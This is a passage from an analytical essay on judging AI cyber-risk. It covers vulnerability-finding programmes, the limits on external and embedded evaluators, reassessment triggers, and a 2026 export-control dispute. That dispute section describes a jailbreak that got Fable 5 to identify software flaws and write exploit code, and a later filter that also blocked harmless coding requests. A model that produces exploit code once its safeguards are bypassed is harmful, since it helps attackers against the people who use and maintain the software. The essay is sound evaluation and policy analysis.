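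The programme was meant to raise r in the formula by giving defenders a head start. The early discoveries suggested that they would benefit from one. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

Repairs were much slower than discoveries. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* progress report (May 22, 2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model rated 6,202 flaws as high- or critical-severity. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that rating for 1,094. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75.

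Many of the 530 flaws were still within the usual 90-day period for repairs, and Anthropic had probably missed some unannounced fixes. But some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have the fix, so repairs that have reached users are a better measure of the head start than discoveries. Businesses fixing their own code did better, using the weaker, publicly available Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. More help for volunteer maintainers might therefore have raised r more than a stronger model would have.

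On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing from more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The programme had only about 200 organisations, so a small water utility would have had to rely on its software suppliers being among them. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported that confidentiality terms limited what partners could pass on until Anthropic relaxed them.

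In the same June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. One week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5 with what it called its strongest safeguards so far. Both statements could be true if the safeguards were nearly finished when it made the announcement. Outsiders can judge such a change more easily when a team publishes in advance what its safeguards must achieve.

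In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals and moved Glasswing members into one of them. Graded access makes a restriction less of a hindrance to defenders, because those who don't qualify for the least restricted tools may still get something useful.

### How much can outside evaluators add?

Outside evaluators don't share a developer's interest in a reassuring answer, but they often have too little time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, testers said they sometimes got days instead of weeks before a release, often through a single connection with usage limits that they shared with other groups. One firm wanted to build a harder security test from unpublished flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said evaluators have to stay on good terms with companies because companies give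 them access voluntarily.

Developers can also control what evaluators publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

Testing just before release also misses harm that occurs earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It offers this service, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument about timing is sound. Evaluators already inside when a jump occurs can also start work immediately.

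Several companies adopted versions of this idea in autumn 2026. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions, though it can require some redactions. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

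OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo kept the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept its chief executive's promise of employee-level access (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Researchers who spoke to NPR made a similar complaint (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

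Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no agreed standard exists yet for what embedded evaluators may see, how they report it or who pays them. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter proposing such a standard. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, no pay that depends on their findings, and no other significant business with the company. They also want several organisations to assess each developer and to publish their disagreements. That would help a team judge whether two reassuring reports are independent.

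Better access doesn't always give the public better evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where noted, the developers had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. By November, with deeper access to one company, METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative. The most revealing evidence is often the most valuable to competitors, so this conflict between access and publication will probably continue. A useful minimum is for evaluators to have the right to disclose whether a finding depends on redacted material, so that readers know how much they are taking on trust.

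### Preparing before the next jump

A team has little time to design a procedure after a jump, so it should prepare one beforehand. A good first step is to write down the assumptions behind each threat model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends stating what skills, tools and resources an attack needs and linking each threat to specific capability tests. For the water utility, the list would include "checking hundreds of contractors for a weak account is impractical for any attacker". An evaluator who read that line after B arrived might have noticed that it was no longer true. The Forum's advice reflects discussions among its member companies, and the paper gives no evidence that teams with such lists assess risks more accurately.

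A reassessment trigger is an event or result, named in advance, after which a team must reopen its threat assessment. Under its policy, Anthropic must publish a discussion of any released model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. That trigger worked for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and a numerical threshold would leave less room for argument.

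A lower trigger catches more accelerations but also raises more false alarms. In the earlier example, models scattered around the old trend with a standard deviation of 2.5 months ordinarily and 6 months after a break. If the team measures the lead exactly, a trigger at 3 months would go off for about 12% of ordinary models and 62% of models that mark an acceleration. At 5 months, the figures would be 2% and 40%. The lower trigger is probably better, because reopening an assessment is usually much less disruptive than delaying a release.

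Even the lower trigger would miss more than a third of accelerations when the first model appears, so a team needs other triggers too, such as a saturated rule-out test, an attack that no earlier model had completed, or a new version of a model it has already assessed. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using training compute as an initial signal, then comparing the new model with a reference model. Compute alone would miss a jump that came from a better training method.

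Expiry dates guard against gradual change, which may never set off a trigger. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.2 months, new models will manage tasks about 1.4 times as long after two months and 2.7 times as long after six. An assessment that has not expired after six months may therefore describe models much weaker than the current ones. METR's spring report gave the exact four weeks it covered, which makes it harder to cite as a judgment on later models. None of these sources shows that expiry dates prevent mistakes, and a team gains nothing from an expiry date if it renews the assessment without new evidence.

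Rehearsals have somewhat better support, mostly from other professions. Varied practice helped airline pilots handle a related emergency. Anthropic wished it had rehearsed its 24-hour review on an earlier model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined attack stage by stage. A team can also use a rehearsal to settle who has the authority to stop a release, as fire crews do with incident command. But nobody has tested whether rehearsals improve evaluators' judgment after a real jump.

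Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, also devised the premortem. Before approving a plan, team members imagine that it has already failed and each write down why. For B, they might read: "It is six months from now, and the gang has shut down the utility with B's help. What happened?" A junior member can mention the forgotten contractors without seeming disloyal, because the exercise assumes the plan has failed. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, premortems reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and the experiment didn't show that the plans worked better, but a premortem is still worth an hour of a team's time.

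### False alarms and suspicious motives

A team that follows the 2% threshold will often restrict models that turn out to be harmless. Suppose it delays 50 models, each with exactly a 2% chance of being dangerous. On average, 49 of the delays are unnecessary. The 50 delays do 50 units of harm in total, and the one that was needed averts a quarter of 200 units, which is also 50. A team can therefore make good decisions and still have a high rate of false alarms.

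But staff and customers may learn to ignore warnings, in which case the next restriction will prevent less harm. The calculation should include that loss. A team can limit the damage by publishing its probability estimate when it acts. People can later compare "We think there is a 5% chance of this" with the record, whereas "this model is dangerous" will simply sound wrong after a year without harm.

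A restriction also harms defenders who lose access to the model. Small hospitals and utilities can become less safe if they have to wait for permission to use it while attackers find another one. C should include that harm as well as the developer's lost sales.

Critics also suspect that developers exaggerate danger to advertise their products. A claim that a model is too powerful to release attracts attention, and free credits for large companies can create paying customers. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ended. But a developer that withholds a product from the public gives up sales. Since developers have commercial reasons both to make such a claim and not to, their motives are poor evidence about the model. Independent tests are better evidence, and those of Mythos Preview supported the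 claim of a large advance more clearly for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

A government can also act before it has good evidence. On June 2, 2026, a White House order created a voluntary system under which officials could review certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners.

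Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

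The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the danger grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and revealed only minor flaws.

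Later tests supported Anthropic on the main technical point. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models identified the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, removing Fable 5 averted almost none of the harm from this technique, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. With r close to zero, even certainty that the technique worked would not have justified the order.

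These were Anthropic's tests of its own product, and the officials may have had a different worry. A bypass that reveals something harmless might also unlock abilities that no weaker model has. A short suspension to investigate this could meet the threshold even if the probability were quite low. But officials could first have learned a great deal by giving the same code and prompts to an older model, a test that would probably have taken only hours.

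The order's breadth is harder to defend. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warns that barring them from the models could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, which would have left attackers an easy substitute. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military use. Nobody has proved that, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the order had no published standards.

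On June 26, the government let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Some users complained that they had lost access to routine help with coding and biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

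The Center for American Progress argues that the episode turned the voluntary system into licensing in practice. Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

After the reversal, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The first of these scores is close to an estimate of r. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have had a very low first score, and officials could have asked for that score before they sent the letter.
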